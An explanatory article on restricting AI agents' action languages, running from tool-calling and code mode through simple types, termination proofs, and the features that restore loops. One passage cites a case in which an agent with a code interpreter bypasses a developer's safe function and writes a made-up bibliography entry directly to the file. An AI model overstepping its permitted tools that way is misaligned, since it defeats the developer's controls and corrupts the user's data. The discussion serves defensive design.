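# Typed and terminating action languages for AI agents: what they guarantee and what they give up

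## Action languages, programs and types

An action language is the language in which an AI agent states its next action. It may allow only a request to look up the weather, or it may be a general-purpose programming language such as Python. A runtime, the ordinary software around the model, executes whatever the agent writes. The choice of language therefore determines what the agent can do in one step and how much a mistaken or manipulated agent can break. An option between the two extremes, drawn from programming language theory, is to let the agent write programs, but only in a typed language in which every program halts. The smallest standard example is the simply typed lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church published in 1940.

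Researchers already apply types to agents for two different purposes. *$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) models an agent as a simply typed program that can call language models and tools and can repeat itself up to a fixed number of times, and proves that the repetition ends as long as each call returns. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses types to restrict the effects of an agent's program, such as which files it may write, but leaves the program free to recurse. The two guarantees are independent, so a program that halts can still delete the wrong file, and limiting which files a program may touch doesn't make it halt. Neither guarantees that the agent itself stops, since it can keep writing new programs.

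### What an agent is

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a runtime that reads the text, performs the action and reports the result. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents Ark, a coding agent kept deliberately small so that its parts are easy to see. Its central loop is 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the runtime sends the model its instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with one request for a tool, a function the runtime can run, such as reading a file, searching for a string or running the project's tests. The runtime runs the tool and adds the output to the record, because the model retains nothing between passes. The loop ends when the model returns the action `finish`, or with an error after a preset number of passes.

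The agent's outer loop is this cycle of prompting the model, running what it wrote and prompting it again. A cap like Ark's limits the number of passes, not the time they take, so a tool call that never returns stalls the loop without triggering the cap.

### The ladder of action languages

Action languages can be ordered so that each includes the ones before it. The simplest is the single tool call, which Varda and Pai describe in *Code Mode*, a post on the blog of the infrastructure company Cloudflare. To answer a question about the weather in Austin, the model first emits a marker, learned in training, that opens a tool call. It then writes the tool's name and the location in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, and emits a second marker to close the call. The runtime pauses the model, makes the call and returns the result to the model.

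On the second rung the model writes a fixed list of calls, and the runtime makes them in order, passing earlier results to later calls. A plan with branches adds choices that depend on those results. Anthropic's developer guide *Programmatic tool calling* has an example in which the program checks a file's size, then reads the whole file if it is small or a summary otherwise.

The fourth rung is a script with loops over finite lists. It can repeat an action once for each item in a list, provided that the list is complete before the loop starts. An ordinary Python `for` loop does not enforce this condition, so a loop that keeps appending to the list it is reading never ends. The top rung is unrestricted Python. It also allows `while` loops, which repeat until some condition changes, and general recursion, which lets a function call itself with no guarantee that the calls will end.

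Three tasks tell the rungs apart. Task A is to email every customer on a list of overdue invoices. Task B is to retry a payment until it succeeds. Task C is to follow links from a starting page until a given page turns up. In Python they might look like this:

```python
# Task A
for customer in overdue:
    send(reminder(customer))

# Task B
while not pay(invoice):
    pass

# Task C
queue = [start]
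while queue:
    page = fetch(queue.pop(0))
    if is_target(page):
        break
    queue.extend(page.links)
```

The loop in task A runs exactly once per customer. In task B, the number of passes can't be known in advance, and the loop never ends if the bank has cancelled the card. In task C, the queue grows as the loop works through it. If the search kept a record of visited pages, it would end on any site with finitely many pages, but a web server can generate a new page for every request, as an online calendar does with its link to the next month.

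| Action language | A: email the list | B: retry the payment | C: find the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool call | One model turn per customer | One model turn per attempt | One model turn per page |
| Fixed list of calls | Yes, if the model has already seen the list | No: the later charges go out even after a success | No: the links are unknown in advance |
| Plan with branches | As above | As many attempts as the plan spells out | As many pages as the plan spells out |
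| Loops over finite lists | Yes, for a list of any length | Up to a limit set beforehand | Up to a limit set beforehand |
| Unrestricted Python | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding a limit changes both tasks, B and C, but it matters more for the page search than for the payment program. Few businesses want a payment program that retries forever, and after five failed charges a person should probably look at the account anyway. OpenAI's guide to a similar feature, *Programmatic Tool Calling*, includes a template for developers' instructions to the model, with a line that caps retries after a temporary failure at a number the developer chooses. A capped search is less satisfactory because, if it finds nothing, the page may still exist one link further on.

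An agent limited to single tool calls (the first row of the table) can still carry out all three tasks, because the outer loop supplies the repetition. An agent can therefore run unbounded loops even if its action language doesn't allow them.

### Why agents came to write code

Early agents acted through JSON messages, each holding one call to one tool. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for letting the model write Python instead. In a single action, a program can keep results in variables, feed one tool's output into another, branch and loop. Code also gave the best success rate on 12 of the 17 models they tested. Varda and Pai also favor code because models have trained on millions of open-source projects, whereas the only tool calls they have seen are largely contrived examples that the models' developers made.

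Another reason to have agents write programs was to save model turns and tokens (the units in which models read and write text). In an example from Anthropic, an agent checks the travel budgets of 20 employees. With single calls, the model takes 20 turns and reads thousands of expense lines, whereas one script can make all 20 lookups and return only the names of those who overspent. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* makes the same case for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. When an agent uses single calls to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another, the full text passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens.

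In both companies' current products, the program stops at each tool call, waits for the answer and then continues. Proofs about agent programs treat such a call as an oracle call, a black box assumed to return. Anthropic's runtime partly satisfies this assumption by raising an error inside the program if a call has had no answer after about four minutes.

Most of the sample programs in Anthropic's guide would fit on the fourth rung. They loop over five sales regions or three servers, sometimes with an early exit. But they are written in full Python, and some natural uses need it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, for example, suggests using a script to wait for a deployment notice in Slack, instead of having an agent alternate between checking and sleeping. That script has the same structure as task B.

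A code interpreter lets agents do more, but it also brings new risks. Zhou and colleagues describe an agent that must compile a bibliography using only records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer supplies a safe function that adds a record to the file. An agent with a code interpreter can bypass it and use the standard library's file-writing function to store a made-up reference. The developer can prevent this by removing the interpreter and offering one tool that fetches a record and writes it in a single step. But then, to find the earliest paper, the model has to inspect the entries one at a time instead of using one line of code.

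mcp-use's *Code Mode* documents a feature that runs the agent's code inside the developer's own application. It warns that this code can reach the operating system, files and stored credentials, no matter which built-in functions the interpreter hides. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment with few outside connections. OpenAI runs each generated JavaScript program without network access or a general file system, so the program can affect the outside world only through tools the developer has enabled. Varda and Pai's sandbox also keeps access keys out of the program's reach.

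These measures restrict a program's effects but not its loops, so a JavaScript program with no network access can still run until something outside it stops it. OpenAI's advice on which actions belong in programs is also based on effects rather than termination. By default, it recommends single calls for anything that writes data or needs approval. Task A is certain to halt if each email call returns, but by that standard it does not belong in a program, because an email cannot be taken back.

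### The lambda calculus

To state exactly what a restriction on programs guarantees, one needs a language small enough to reason about completely. The lambda calculus is the usual choice. As Selinger (2008), in *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, sets it out, its expressions, or terms, take only three forms:

- a variable, such as $x$;
- an abstraction $\lambda x.\,M$, the function that takes $x$ and returns $M$;
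- an application $M\,N$, the function $M$ with $N$ as its argument.

Application groups to the left, so $M\,N\,P$ means $(M\,N)\,P$. A function of two arguments takes the first and returns a function of the second.

Computation has a single rule, β-reduction. Where a term contains an abstraction with an argument next to it, replace the pair by the body of the abstraction, with the argument in place of the variable:

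$$(\lambda x.\,M)\,N \;\to\; M[N/x]$$

(If the substitution would confuse two variables of the same name, one renames the inner one first.) When no such pair remains, the term is in normal form and the computation halts with that term as its result.

One of Selinger's examples shows the rule at work. The term $\lambda f.\lambda x.\,f(f\,x)$ takes a function and applies it twice. With squaring as the function and 5 as the starting number, and with ordinary arithmetic added for readability, it reduces as follows:

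$$
\begin{aligned}
&(\lambda f.\lambda x.\,f(f\,x))\;(\lambda y.\,y^2)\;5\\
\to\;&(\lambda x.\,(\lambda y.\,y^2)((\lambda y.\,y^2)\,x))\;5\\
\to\;&(\lambda y.\,y^2)((\lambda y.\,y^2)\,5)\\
\to\;&(\lambda y.\,y^2)\;25\\
\to\;&625
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step replaces $f$ with squaring, the second replaces $x$ with 5, and the last two compute the squares, starting with the inner one.

The arithmetic is a convenience, because numbers, truth values and lists can all be encoded as pure lambda terms. The three forms alone are enough to compute everything that a Turing machine can. A language this powerful must include some terms that never reach a normal form. For example, $(\lambda x.\,x\,x)(\lambda x.\,x\,x)$ reduces to itself in one step, so its reduction never ends.

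### Simple types

A type describes what kind of value a term yields. In the simply typed calculus, types come from a few base types and one way of combining them: if $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are types, then $\sigma \to \tau$ is the type of functions from $\sigma$ to $\tau$. The presentation in *Foundations* (2020) also allows constants, each with a type fixed in advance. For an agent, the tools can play that part. Task A might use two:

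$$\text{reminder} : \text{Customer} \to \text{Email} \qquad\quad \text{send} : \text{Email} \to \text{Receipt}$$

Three rules determine the type of every other term. In these rules, the context $\Gamma$ is a list of variables with their types, and $\Gamma \vdash M : \tau$ means that $M$ has type $\tau$ in that context. The statement below a line holds if everything above the line holds.

$$
\frac{x : \sigma \text{ is in } \Gamma}{\Gamma \vdash x : \sigma}
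\qquad
\frac{\Gamma \vdash M : \sigma \to \tau \quad\; \Gamma \vdash N : \sigma}{\Gamma \vdash M\,N : \tau}
\qquad
\frac{\Gamma,\, x : \sigma \vdash M : \tau}{\Gamma \vdash \lambda x.\,M : \sigma \to \tau}
$$

The typing rules can be stated in words close to those of *Gentzen-Mints-Zucker duality* (2020). A variable has the type assigned to it in the context. If $M$ is a function from $\sigma$ to $\tau$ and $N$ has type $\sigma$, then $M\,N$ has type $\tau$. If $M$ has type $\tau$ whenever $x$ has type $\sigma$, then $\lambda x.\,M$ is a function from $\sigma$ to $\tau$. A term that gets a type by these rules is well typed, and the type checker rejects all other terms before anything runs.

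The body of task A makes a convenient test. It is the function that takes one customer and sends one reminder, $\lambda c.\,\text{send}\,(\text{reminder}\;c)$, where $c$ has type Customer. The checker works from the inside out:

1. By the variable rule, $c$ has type Customer.
2. The constant reminder takes a Customer and returns an Email, so by the application rule $\text{reminder}\;c$ has type Email.
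3. The constant send takes an Email and returns a Receipt, so by the same rule $\text{send}\,(\text{reminder}\;c)$ has type Receipt.
4. By the abstraction rule, the whole term has type $\text{Customer} \to \text{Receipt}$.

Had the model written $\text{send}\;c$ instead, the check would have failed at the application, because send takes an Email and $c$ is a Customer.

To cover the whole list, the language designer can add another constant, *each*, which takes a function of type $\text{Customer} \to \text{Receipt}$ and a finite list of customers and applies the function to every customer. Task A is then a single well-typed term, and the designer, rather than the agent, has written the loop inside *each*. But the designer could also add a constant that repeats an action until it succeeds. Task B would then be well typed too, and programs that use this constant might never halt. Any guarantee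 about such a language therefore depends on its constants as well as its rules.

### The halting problem

Types reject some programs that would have run perfectly well. A better checker can't avoid this by working out whether each program halts, because no tool can do that correctly for every Python program. This result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem. To see why it holds, suppose a function `halts(p, x)` always returned the correct answer to whether program `p` halts on input `x`. We could then write a program `contrary` that takes a program `p`, calls `halts(p, p)`, loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it loops if `halts` returns yes and stops if `halts` returns no. The answer is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist. The same limit holds for the untyped lambda calculus, where, as *Context-Free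 Language Theory Formalization* (2015) notes, no procedure decides whether a given term has a normal form.

If a checker for an agent's programs always returns a verdict and never accepts a program that runs forever, it must reject some programs that halt. Accepting every program that halts would mean solving the halting problem, which is impossible. The checker can't just run the program and wait, because it would never return a verdict on a program that runs forever.

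Simple types reject such programs early. The term $(\lambda z.\,z\,z)(\lambda w.\,w)$ reaches its normal form, $\lambda w.\,w$, in two steps, but it has no simple type because it applies $z$ to itself. Little is lost here, because $\lambda w.\,w$ is well typed and the agent could have written it directly. A task becomes impossible only if the language excludes every program that performs it, as a language in which all programs halt excludes every program for task B in its original wording.

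### The question in exact form

Take a runtime with a fixed set of tools, and let $L$ be the set of programs that it accepts from the agent. The case for or against a terminating action language then comes down to three questions about $L$:

1. Which programs belong to $L$, and can a checker decide this before any of them runs?
2. What holds of every program in $L$, for every input and every sequence of answers from tools and models, on the assumption that each call returns: that the program halts, that it has only permitted effects, or that the agent running it stops?
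3. For which tasks does unrestricted Python have a program while $L$ has none?

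## How simple types rule out self-application and force termination

A runtime that accepts only well-typed terms of the simply typed lambda calculus runs only programs that halt. The typing rules don't mention loops or halting, but they reject self-application (applying a function to itself), which is how programs in the untyped calculus loop. Showing that every remaining program halts requires a separate proof.

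### How self-application makes loops

The looping term $(\lambda x.\,x\,x)(\lambda x.\,x\,x)$, which logicians call $\Omega$, consists of two copies of a function that applies its argument to itself. To reduce it, take the body of the left copy, $x\,x$, and put the right copy in place of each $x$:

$$(\lambda x.\,x\,x)\,(\lambda x.\,x\,x)\;\to\;(x\,x)[(\lambda x.\,x\,x)/x]\;=\;(\lambda x.\,x\,x)\,(\lambda x.\,x\,x)$$

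The result is the term we started with. $\Omega$ contains only one redex (an abstraction applied to an argument), so no other order of reduction avoids the loop. If each body had a third $x$, the term would also gain a copy of $\lambda x.\,x\,x\,x$ at every step.

$\Omega$ loops without doing anything. The Y combinator, due to the logician Haskell Curry, turns the same trick into recursion by inserting a function $f$ in front of the self-application:

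$$Y = \lambda f.\,(\lambda x.\,f(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,f(x\,x))$$

Applied to a function $F$, it reduces like this:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y\,F \;\to\;& (\lambda x.\,F(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,F(x\,x))\\
\to\;& F\big((\lambda x.\,F(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,F(x\,x))\big)\\
\to\;& F\big(F\big((\lambda x.\,F(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,F(x\,x))\big)\big)\;\to\;\cdots
\end{aligned}
$$

Each step adds one more $F$ on the outside and leaves the term that copies itself unchanged inside. $Y\,F$ is therefore a fixed point of $F$, a solution of $X = F\,X$, and a recursive definition is an equation of this form. Barendregt and Manzonetto (2011) point out in *Turing's contributions to lambda calculus* that $Y\,F$ and $F(Y\,F)$ reduce to a common term, but the first doesn't reduce to the second. In 1937 Alan Turing published a variant, $\Theta = A\,A$ with $A = \lambda x.\lambda y.\,y(x\,x\,y)$, for which $\Theta\,F$ does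 reduce to $F(\Theta\,F)$, in two steps.

With $\Theta$, an agent could write task B, the payment program that retries until it succeeds, without a `while` loop and without a function that mentions its own name. Add constants for making a payment and for choosing between two branches, and let

$$F = \lambda r.\lambda i.\;\text{if } \text{pay}\;i \text{ then done else } r\;i$$

The variable $r$ stands for "try again". The program then unfolds as follows:

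$$\Theta\,F\;\text{invoice}\;\to\;\cdots\;\to\;\text{if } \text{pay}\;\text{invoice} \text{ then done else } \Theta\,F\;\text{invoice}$$

If the payment fails, the original program remains. An interpreter that evaluates arguments first, as Python does, requires a slightly longer combinator that delays the inner copy. So a developer who removes `while` and named functions from Python but keeps anonymous functions hasn't removed loops. The program `(lambda x: x(x))(lambda x: x(x))` is $\Omega$, and it runs until it hits the interpreter's limit on nested calls.

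### Why x x has no simple type

Suppose that $x\,x$ had a simple type. The context gives the variable $x$ a single type, say $\sigma$. By the application rule, the $x$ on the left must be a function, so $\sigma$ has the form $\sigma_1 \to \sigma_2$. The $x$ on the right is that function's argument, so $\sigma$ is also $\sigma_1$. Together these give

$$\sigma_1 = \sigma_1 \to \sigma_2$$

But the right-hand side contains everything on the left plus an arrow and at least one more symbol. Simple types are finite, so the two sides can't be equal, and no simple type satisfies the equation.

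The typing rules assign a type to a term only if they assign types to all its parts. Any term containing $x\,x$ is therefore untypable, including $\Omega$, $Y$ and $\Theta$. A function can still be applied to a separate copy of itself. In $(\lambda x.\,x)(\lambda x.\,x)$, the two identity functions can have different types, $(\sigma\to\sigma)\to(\sigma\to\sigma)$ on the left and $\sigma\to\sigma$ on the right, so the term is well typed.

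The checker examines only the program the agent submitted, but reduction keeps rewriting that program into new ones. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) proves that if $M$ has type $\tau$ and reduces to $N$, then $N$ also has type $\tau$. This result, called subject reduction, means that self-application can't appear partway through a run.

### Why this does not yet prove termination

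The rules exclude the best-known looping terms, but some other typed term might still loop. A proof that none does can't rely on the term's length or its number of redexes falling with every step, because reduction copies the argument, along with any redexes inside it, to each place the variable occurs.

Take a base type $b$, a constant $a$ of that type, and a constant $p : b \to b \to b$ that pairs two things up. Let $D = \lambda x.\,p\,x\,x$, which is well typed and duplicates its argument. The term $D(D(D\,a))$ has three redexes. Reducing the outermost one gives

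$$D(D(D\,a))\;\to\;p\,(D(D\,a))\,(D(D\,a))$$

which is longer and has four. Continuing from the outside in, the reduction ends after seven steps, with eight copies of $a$. Reducing from the inside out reaches the same result in three. Reduction can also create redexes that were not there before: $(\lambda f.\,f\,a)(\lambda y.\,y)$ reduces to $(\lambda y.\,y)\,a$, in which the identity function has acquired an argument.

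Turing found a quantity that does fall if one picks the right redex each time. He had attended Church's lectures on the type system at Princeton in 1937–38, before Church published it in 1940. Turing's proof, from about 1942, stayed in an unfinished typescript until his former student Robin Gandy published it in 1980 in *An Early Proof of Normalization by A.M. Turing*. Gandy knew of no published proof earlier than one from 1958, but historians have since found that Gerhard Gentzen had proved a result about logical derivations that implies Turing's.

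In Barendregt and Manzonetto's version of Turing's argument, the length of a redex is the number of symbols in the type of its function, so a redex whose function has type $b \to b$ has length 3. For any term, let $k$ be the length of its longest redexes and $n$ the number of redexes of that length. The strategy always reduces the rightmost redex of length $k$. This removes one redex of that length and can copy only redexes further to the right, which are all shorter. Any redex it creates is shorter too, because the new function's type is a proper part of the old one's. Each step therefore lowers $n$ or, if $n$ was 1, lowers $k$. Since $k$ can fall only finitely many times, and $n$ only finitely many times before $k$ falls, the strategy reaches a normal form.

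For $D(D(D\,a))$ the pair $(k, n)$ starts at $(3, 3)$. Reducing the rightmost redex each time, which here is the innermost, gives $(3, 2)$, then $(3, 1)$, then a normal form. Starting with the outermost redex instead would raise the pair to $(3, 4)$. Turing first wrote that reducing any redex of the highest order would do, then added the condition that it be the rightmost, which this example shows he needed.

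He had proved weak normalization, which means that from every typed term, some order of reduction leads to a normal form. Strong normalization means that every order leads to one. The untyped term $(\lambda x.\lambda y.\,y)\,\Omega$ has only the weaker property. Its left-hand function ignores its argument, so reducing the outer redex gives $\lambda y.\,y$ in one step, but an order that always reduces $\Omega$ first goes on forever.

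The difference matters for an agent's runtime because an ordinary interpreter evaluates in an order fixed by its design, usually arguments first, and doesn't search for the rightmost redex with the longest type. Turing's theorem alone doesn't show that a typed program halts on such an interpreter. Strong normalization means that it halts on every interpreter, including one that reorders steps to run faster. Saarland University's *Beta reduction terminates on simply typed terms* credits the first proof of strong normalization to William Tait, who published it in 1967. According to Barendregt and Manzonetto, he had it by 1963.

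### Tait's proof

From here on, a term "terminates" if every sequence of reductions from it is finite. We cannot prove that all typed terms terminate just by assuming that the parts of a term terminate and deducing that the whole does. Ziliani (2012), in *Strong Normalization for Simply Typed Lambda Calculus*, tries this natural induction on the structure of terms first to show where it fails.

A variable can't be reduced, so it terminates. An abstraction $\lambda x.\,N$ can be reduced only inside $N$, which terminates by assumption. The induction fails at an application $M_1\,M_2$. Both parts terminate by assumption, but $M_1$ may reduce to some $\lambda x.\,N$, and substituting $M_2$ for $x$ in $N$ can create reductions that the assumption doesn't cover. This happens in $\Omega$, which applies $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ to itself. Each half is already in normal form, but reducing the application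 never ends.

Tait's remedy was to prove something stronger. A function should not only terminate by itself but also give good results whenever it gets good arguments. The definition of a "good" term, for which the technical word is reducible, goes by recursion on types:

- A term of base type is reducible if it terminates.
- A term $M$ of type $\sigma \to \tau$ is reducible if $M\,N$ is reducible for every reducible $N$ of type $\sigma$.

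The definition of "reducible" at type $\sigma \to \tau$ depends only on its definitions at $\sigma$ and $\tau$. Both types are shorter, so the recursion always ends at base types. This step of the proof relies on simple types being finite.

If $M_1$ and $M_2$ are reducible, then so is $M_1\,M_2$ by definition, which settles the application case. We still have to show that reducible terms terminate and that every typable term is reducible.

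#### Reducible terms terminate

At a function type this isn't obvious, because the definition mentions only what happens after the function gets an argument. Amadio proves it together with two auxiliary facts, by induction on the type:

- Every reducible term terminates.
- A variable applied to any number of terminating terms is reducible. In particular, every variable is reducible.
- If $M[N/x]\,P_1 \cdots P_k$ is reducible and $N$ terminates, then $(\lambda x.\,M)\,N\,P_1 \cdots P_k$ is reducible.

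At a base type the statement about termination holds by definition. A variable applied to terminating terms also terminates, because every reduction step takes place inside one of those terms. The last fact concerns a term that is one step away from a reducible one. A reduction of $(\lambda x.\,M)\,N\,P_1 \cdots P_k$ can't stay inside $M$, $N$ and the $P_i$ forever, because $N$ terminates and every step inside $M$ or a $P_i$ corresponds to a step of $M[N/x]\,P_1 \cdots P_k$, which also terminates. If the reduction contracts the redex at the front, the result is a term that $M[N/x]\,P_1 \cdots P_k$ also reduces to, so the reduction must end. The condition that $N$ terminates is needed for functions that discard their argument. Without it, $(\lambda x.\lambda y.\,y)\,\Omega$ would count as terminating because $\lambda y.\,y$ does.

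Let $M$ be a reducible term of type $\sigma \to \tau$, and assume all three facts hold for $\sigma$ and $\tau$. A variable $x$ of type $\sigma$ is reducible, so $M\,x$ is reducible and therefore terminates. Any infinite reduction of $M$ would give an infinite reduction of $M\,x$, so $M$ also terminates. The other two facts follow by supplying one more reducible argument of type $\sigma$ and using the same fact at the shorter type $\tau$.

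#### Every typable term is reducible

A direct induction fails again, this time at the abstraction. To show that $\lambda x.\,M$ is reducible, one must apply it to an arbitrary reducible $N$, which puts $N$ into $M$, whereas the assumption concerns $M$ with $x$ still in it. So the proof strengthens the claim once more. If $M$ has type $\tau$ in a context $x_1 : \sigma_1, \ldots, x_n : \sigma_n$, then replacing each $x_i$ by any reducible term of type $\sigma_i$ turns $M$ into a reducible term. The induction follows the three typing rules:

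1. If $M$ is a variable, the replacement is reducible by assumption.
2. If $M$ is an application, both parts are reducible after the replacement, and so is the whole, by the definition.
3. If $M$ is $\lambda x.\,M'$ of type $\sigma \to \tau$, take any reducible $N$ of type $\sigma$. The assumption applies to $M'$ with $N$ among the replacements, so $M'[N/x]$ is reducible. $N$ terminates because it is reducible. Hence $(\lambda x.\,M')\,N$, which is one step away, is reducible too, and that is what the definition requires of $\lambda x.\,M'$.

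Finally, replace each variable by itself, which is allowed because variables are reducible. Every typable term is therefore reducible, and every reducible term terminates.

Two well-known teaching versions of the proof, Skorstengaard's *An Introduction to Logical Relations* (2019) and Tolmach's *Normalization of STLC*, prove only that a typed program halts under one fixed evaluation order, which evaluates arguments first and runs nothing inside a function's body until the function is called. This is enough for a runtime that uses that order.

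Tait's argument shows that every reduction ends, but it doesn't attach a number to the term. Miquel's *A combinatorial proof of strong normalisation for the simply typed λ-calculus* defines a function from typed terms to natural numbers whose value falls at every reduction step, whichever redex one chooses.

#### Adding an agent's tools

An agent's language also has constants, and the proof extends to it if every constant is reducible. For task A, $\text{send}$ has type $\text{Email} \to \text{Receipt}$. Its application to a terminating email term terminates because we assume that every oracle call returns, so $\text{send}$ is reducible. The constant *each* is also reducible, because given a reducible function and a list of $n$ customers, it unfolds into $n$ terminating applications. But a constant that repeats an action until it succeeds is not reducible, because the action may never succeed.

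A tool raises a further difficulty when it returns a function rather than data, because the returned function must also be reducible and the checker was never run on it.

### What brings non-termination back

Practical languages nearly always add features to this core, and several common ones restore loops even though the checker still rejects $x\,x$.

#### A fixpoint constant

The simplest such feature is a constant that provides recursion directly. For each type $\tau$, add $\text{fix} : (\tau \to \tau) \to \tau$ with the rule $\text{fix}\;M \to M\,(\text{fix}\;M)$. The smallest loop applies it to the identity function:

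$$\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x)\;\to\;(\lambda x.\,x)\,(\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x))\;\to\;\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x)$$

Amadio adds that this term belongs to every type. Under the usual correspondence between types and propositions, it would therefore prove every proposition, making the language inconsistent as a logic. Python's named functions provide the same feature. For example, `def f(n): return f(n)` loops when called. Liu's cap on the number of repetitions prevents such loops.

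#### Unrestricted recursive types

The proof that $x\,x$ is untypable relied on types being finite. Suppose a language lets programmers declare a type $t$ with $t = t \to b$. If $x$ has type $t$, it is also a function from $t$ to $b$, so $x\,x$ has type $b$. Then $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ has type $t \to b$, which is $t$, so $\Omega$ is a well-typed term of type $b$. Tait's proof fails because reducibility at $t$ would be defined in terms of itself. A programmer can write such a type without noticing, for example by declaring a record type with a field for a function that takes a record of that type.

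Many recursive types are harmless. For example, a list of integers is either empty or an integer followed by a list of integers, a definition that uses no arrow. The proof assistant Coq, whose logic depends on termination, rejects a definition if the new type occurs to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's argument, as Tolmach explains. Severi (2019), in *A Light Modality for Recursion*, instead permits recursive types as long as each recurrence is behind a marker for data that becomes available only at the next moment. Programs can then describe infinite streams, and the only type $\Omega$ gets is a degenerate one made entirely of these markers.

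#### A memory cell that holds a function

In 1964 the computer scientist Peter Landin described how to get recursion from assignment, a technique that programmers call Landin's knot. *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* gives a one-line example, which looks like this in Python:

```python
cell = [lambda n: n]     # a cell holding a harmless function
f = lambda n: cell[0](n) # f calls whatever the cell holds
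cell[0] = f              # now the cell holds f
f(0)                     # f calls f calls f ...
```

No function here mentions itself, and every line would pass a simple type checker because the cell always holds a function from integers to integers. The cycle forms in memory while the program runs. Course notes from the University of Cambridge use the same pattern to build a general recursion operator in OCaml, then list "every well-typed program terminates" as a false theorem.

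Cells that hold only numbers or text don't cause this problem, and researchers have proposed finer restrictions for cells that hold functions. In *One Weird Trick to Untie Landin's Knot*, Koronkevich and Bowman (2023) trace the problem to a function's environment, the outside variables that its body uses. In the example, the environment of `f` contains the cell that will later hold `f`, but the type of `f` doesn't show this. Koronkevich and Bowman assign levels to types so that a cell is always one level above the functions stored in it, and a function is at least as high as the cells it uses. The assignment in the third line then fails the check. They conjecture that the resulting language terminates but haven't proved it. *Type Universes as Allocation Effects* (2024) uses a similar hierarchy to exclude the knot, and *On Decidable and Undecidable Extensions of Simply Typed Lambda Calculus*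 (2024) excludes it by tracking which part of the program owns each cell.

#### Running text as code

Many scripting languages have a function like Python's `eval`, which takes a piece of text and runs it as a program. To a simple type checker, text is a base type like any other, so the contents of the text are invisible to it. Give `eval` the type $\text{Text} \to (\text{Text} \to b)$, and let $w$ be the text "$\lambda s.\,\text{eval}\;s\;s$". Then

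$$\text{eval}\;w\;w\;\to\;(\lambda s.\,\text{eval}\;s\;s)\;w\;\to\;\text{eval}\;w\;w$$

This is $\Omega$ again, except that the program is applied to its own text instead of to itself. In Python, it is written `w = "lambda s: eval(s)(s)"` followed by `eval(w)(w)`.

Type-checking the text before running it doesn't help, because the function inside $w$ is well typed and passes every time. Restricting `eval` to programs in a terminating language without `eval` does work. The same issue arises outside the language when an agent saves code in its memory for later or passes it to a sub-agent.

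### Self-application in languages that terminate

Although removing self-application was enough to make the simply typed calculus terminate, self-application doesn't always cause a loop. The function $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ is harmless when its argument is the identity, and simple types reject that program only because they allow a variable one type. Intersection types, which Mario Coppo and Mariangiola Dezani-Ciancaglini helped to introduce in the late 1970s, allow it several. A term has type $\sigma \wedge \tau$ if it has both type $\sigma$ and type $\tau$. With $x : (\sigma \to \tau) \wedge \sigma$, the left $x$ can serve as a function and the right $x$ as its argument, which gives

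$$\lambda x.\,x\,x \;:\; ((\sigma \to \tau) \wedge \sigma) \to \tau$$

The identity function has both of the types needed here, so the application of $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ to it becomes well typed.

$\Omega$ remains untypable. For the left half to accept the right half as its argument, the right half must have both some type $\sigma \to \tau$ and the type $\sigma$. But the right half applies its own argument to itself, so $\sigma$ must include both some $\sigma' \to \tau$ and $\sigma'$, with $\sigma'$ shorter than $\sigma$. The right half must then have those types too, and the same reasoning requires a still shorter $\sigma''$. Because types are finite, this can't continue forever.

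The terms that have an intersection type are exactly the strongly normalizing ones, meaning those that terminate under every order of evaluation. Deciding whether a term has an intersection type would therefore mean deciding whether it is strongly normalizing, which no procedure can do. Type inference for intersection types is thus undecidable, so a runtime can't use the full system to check arbitrary code that a model writes.

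Weaker versions are usable. If the designer limits how deeply intersections may nest to the left of arrows, type inference becomes decidable again for any fixed limit. The ML family of languages, to which OCaml belongs, takes a simpler approach and lets a program use a named definition at several types. Amadio's example is

$$\lambda y.\;\text{let } x = \lambda z.\,z \text{ in } y\,(x\,x)$$

The checker accepts $x\,x$ here because the definition of $x$ is available. Replacing both occurrences of $x$ with that definition gives $\lambda y.\,y\,((\lambda z.\,z)(\lambda z.\,z))$, a simply typed term, which halts by Tait's theorem.

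## What a language of terminating programs cannot express

Every program in the simply typed lambda calculus halts, but without added constants the calculus can compute very little. For example, it can multiply two numbers but not subtract one from the other. Adding bounded loops and richer types restores almost everything a programmer would miss, but not all of it, because any language whose programs all halt cannot express some function that a halting Python program computes.

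### Numbers in the pure calculus

The pure calculus has no built-in numbers, so it represents the number $n$ by a function that applies another function $n$ times. The term $\lambda f.\lambda x.\,f(f\,x)$, which squared 5 twice in an earlier example, is the numeral 2. With a single base type $o$, all these Church numerals have the type $\text{Nat} = (o \to o) \to o \to o$. Addition and multiplication are short terms:

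$$\text{add} = \lambda m.\lambda n.\lambda f.\lambda x.\; m\,f\,(n\,f\,x) \qquad\quad \text{mult} = \lambda m.\lambda n.\lambda f.\; m\,(n\,f)$$

Adding $m$ and $n$ means applying $f$ $n$ times and then $m$ more times. Multiplying them means applying $f$ $n$ times in each of $m$ rounds. The calculus can also test for zero with the term $\lambda n.\lambda p.\lambda q.\lambda f.\lambda x.\; n\,(\lambda y.\,q\,f\,x)\,(p\,f\,x)$, which gives $p$ if $n$ is 0 and $q$ otherwise, because $\lambda y.\,q\,f\,x$ ignores its argument.

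The logician Helmut Schwichtenberg proved in 1976 that terms that take and return values of type Nat represent exactly the extended polynomials, the functions built from 0, 1, addition, multiplication and the test for zero (as stated in *The Safe Lambda Calculus*, Blum and Ong, 2009). The function $2^n$ is not one of them because it grows too fast, and neither is $n - 1$, which would need a negative coefficient.

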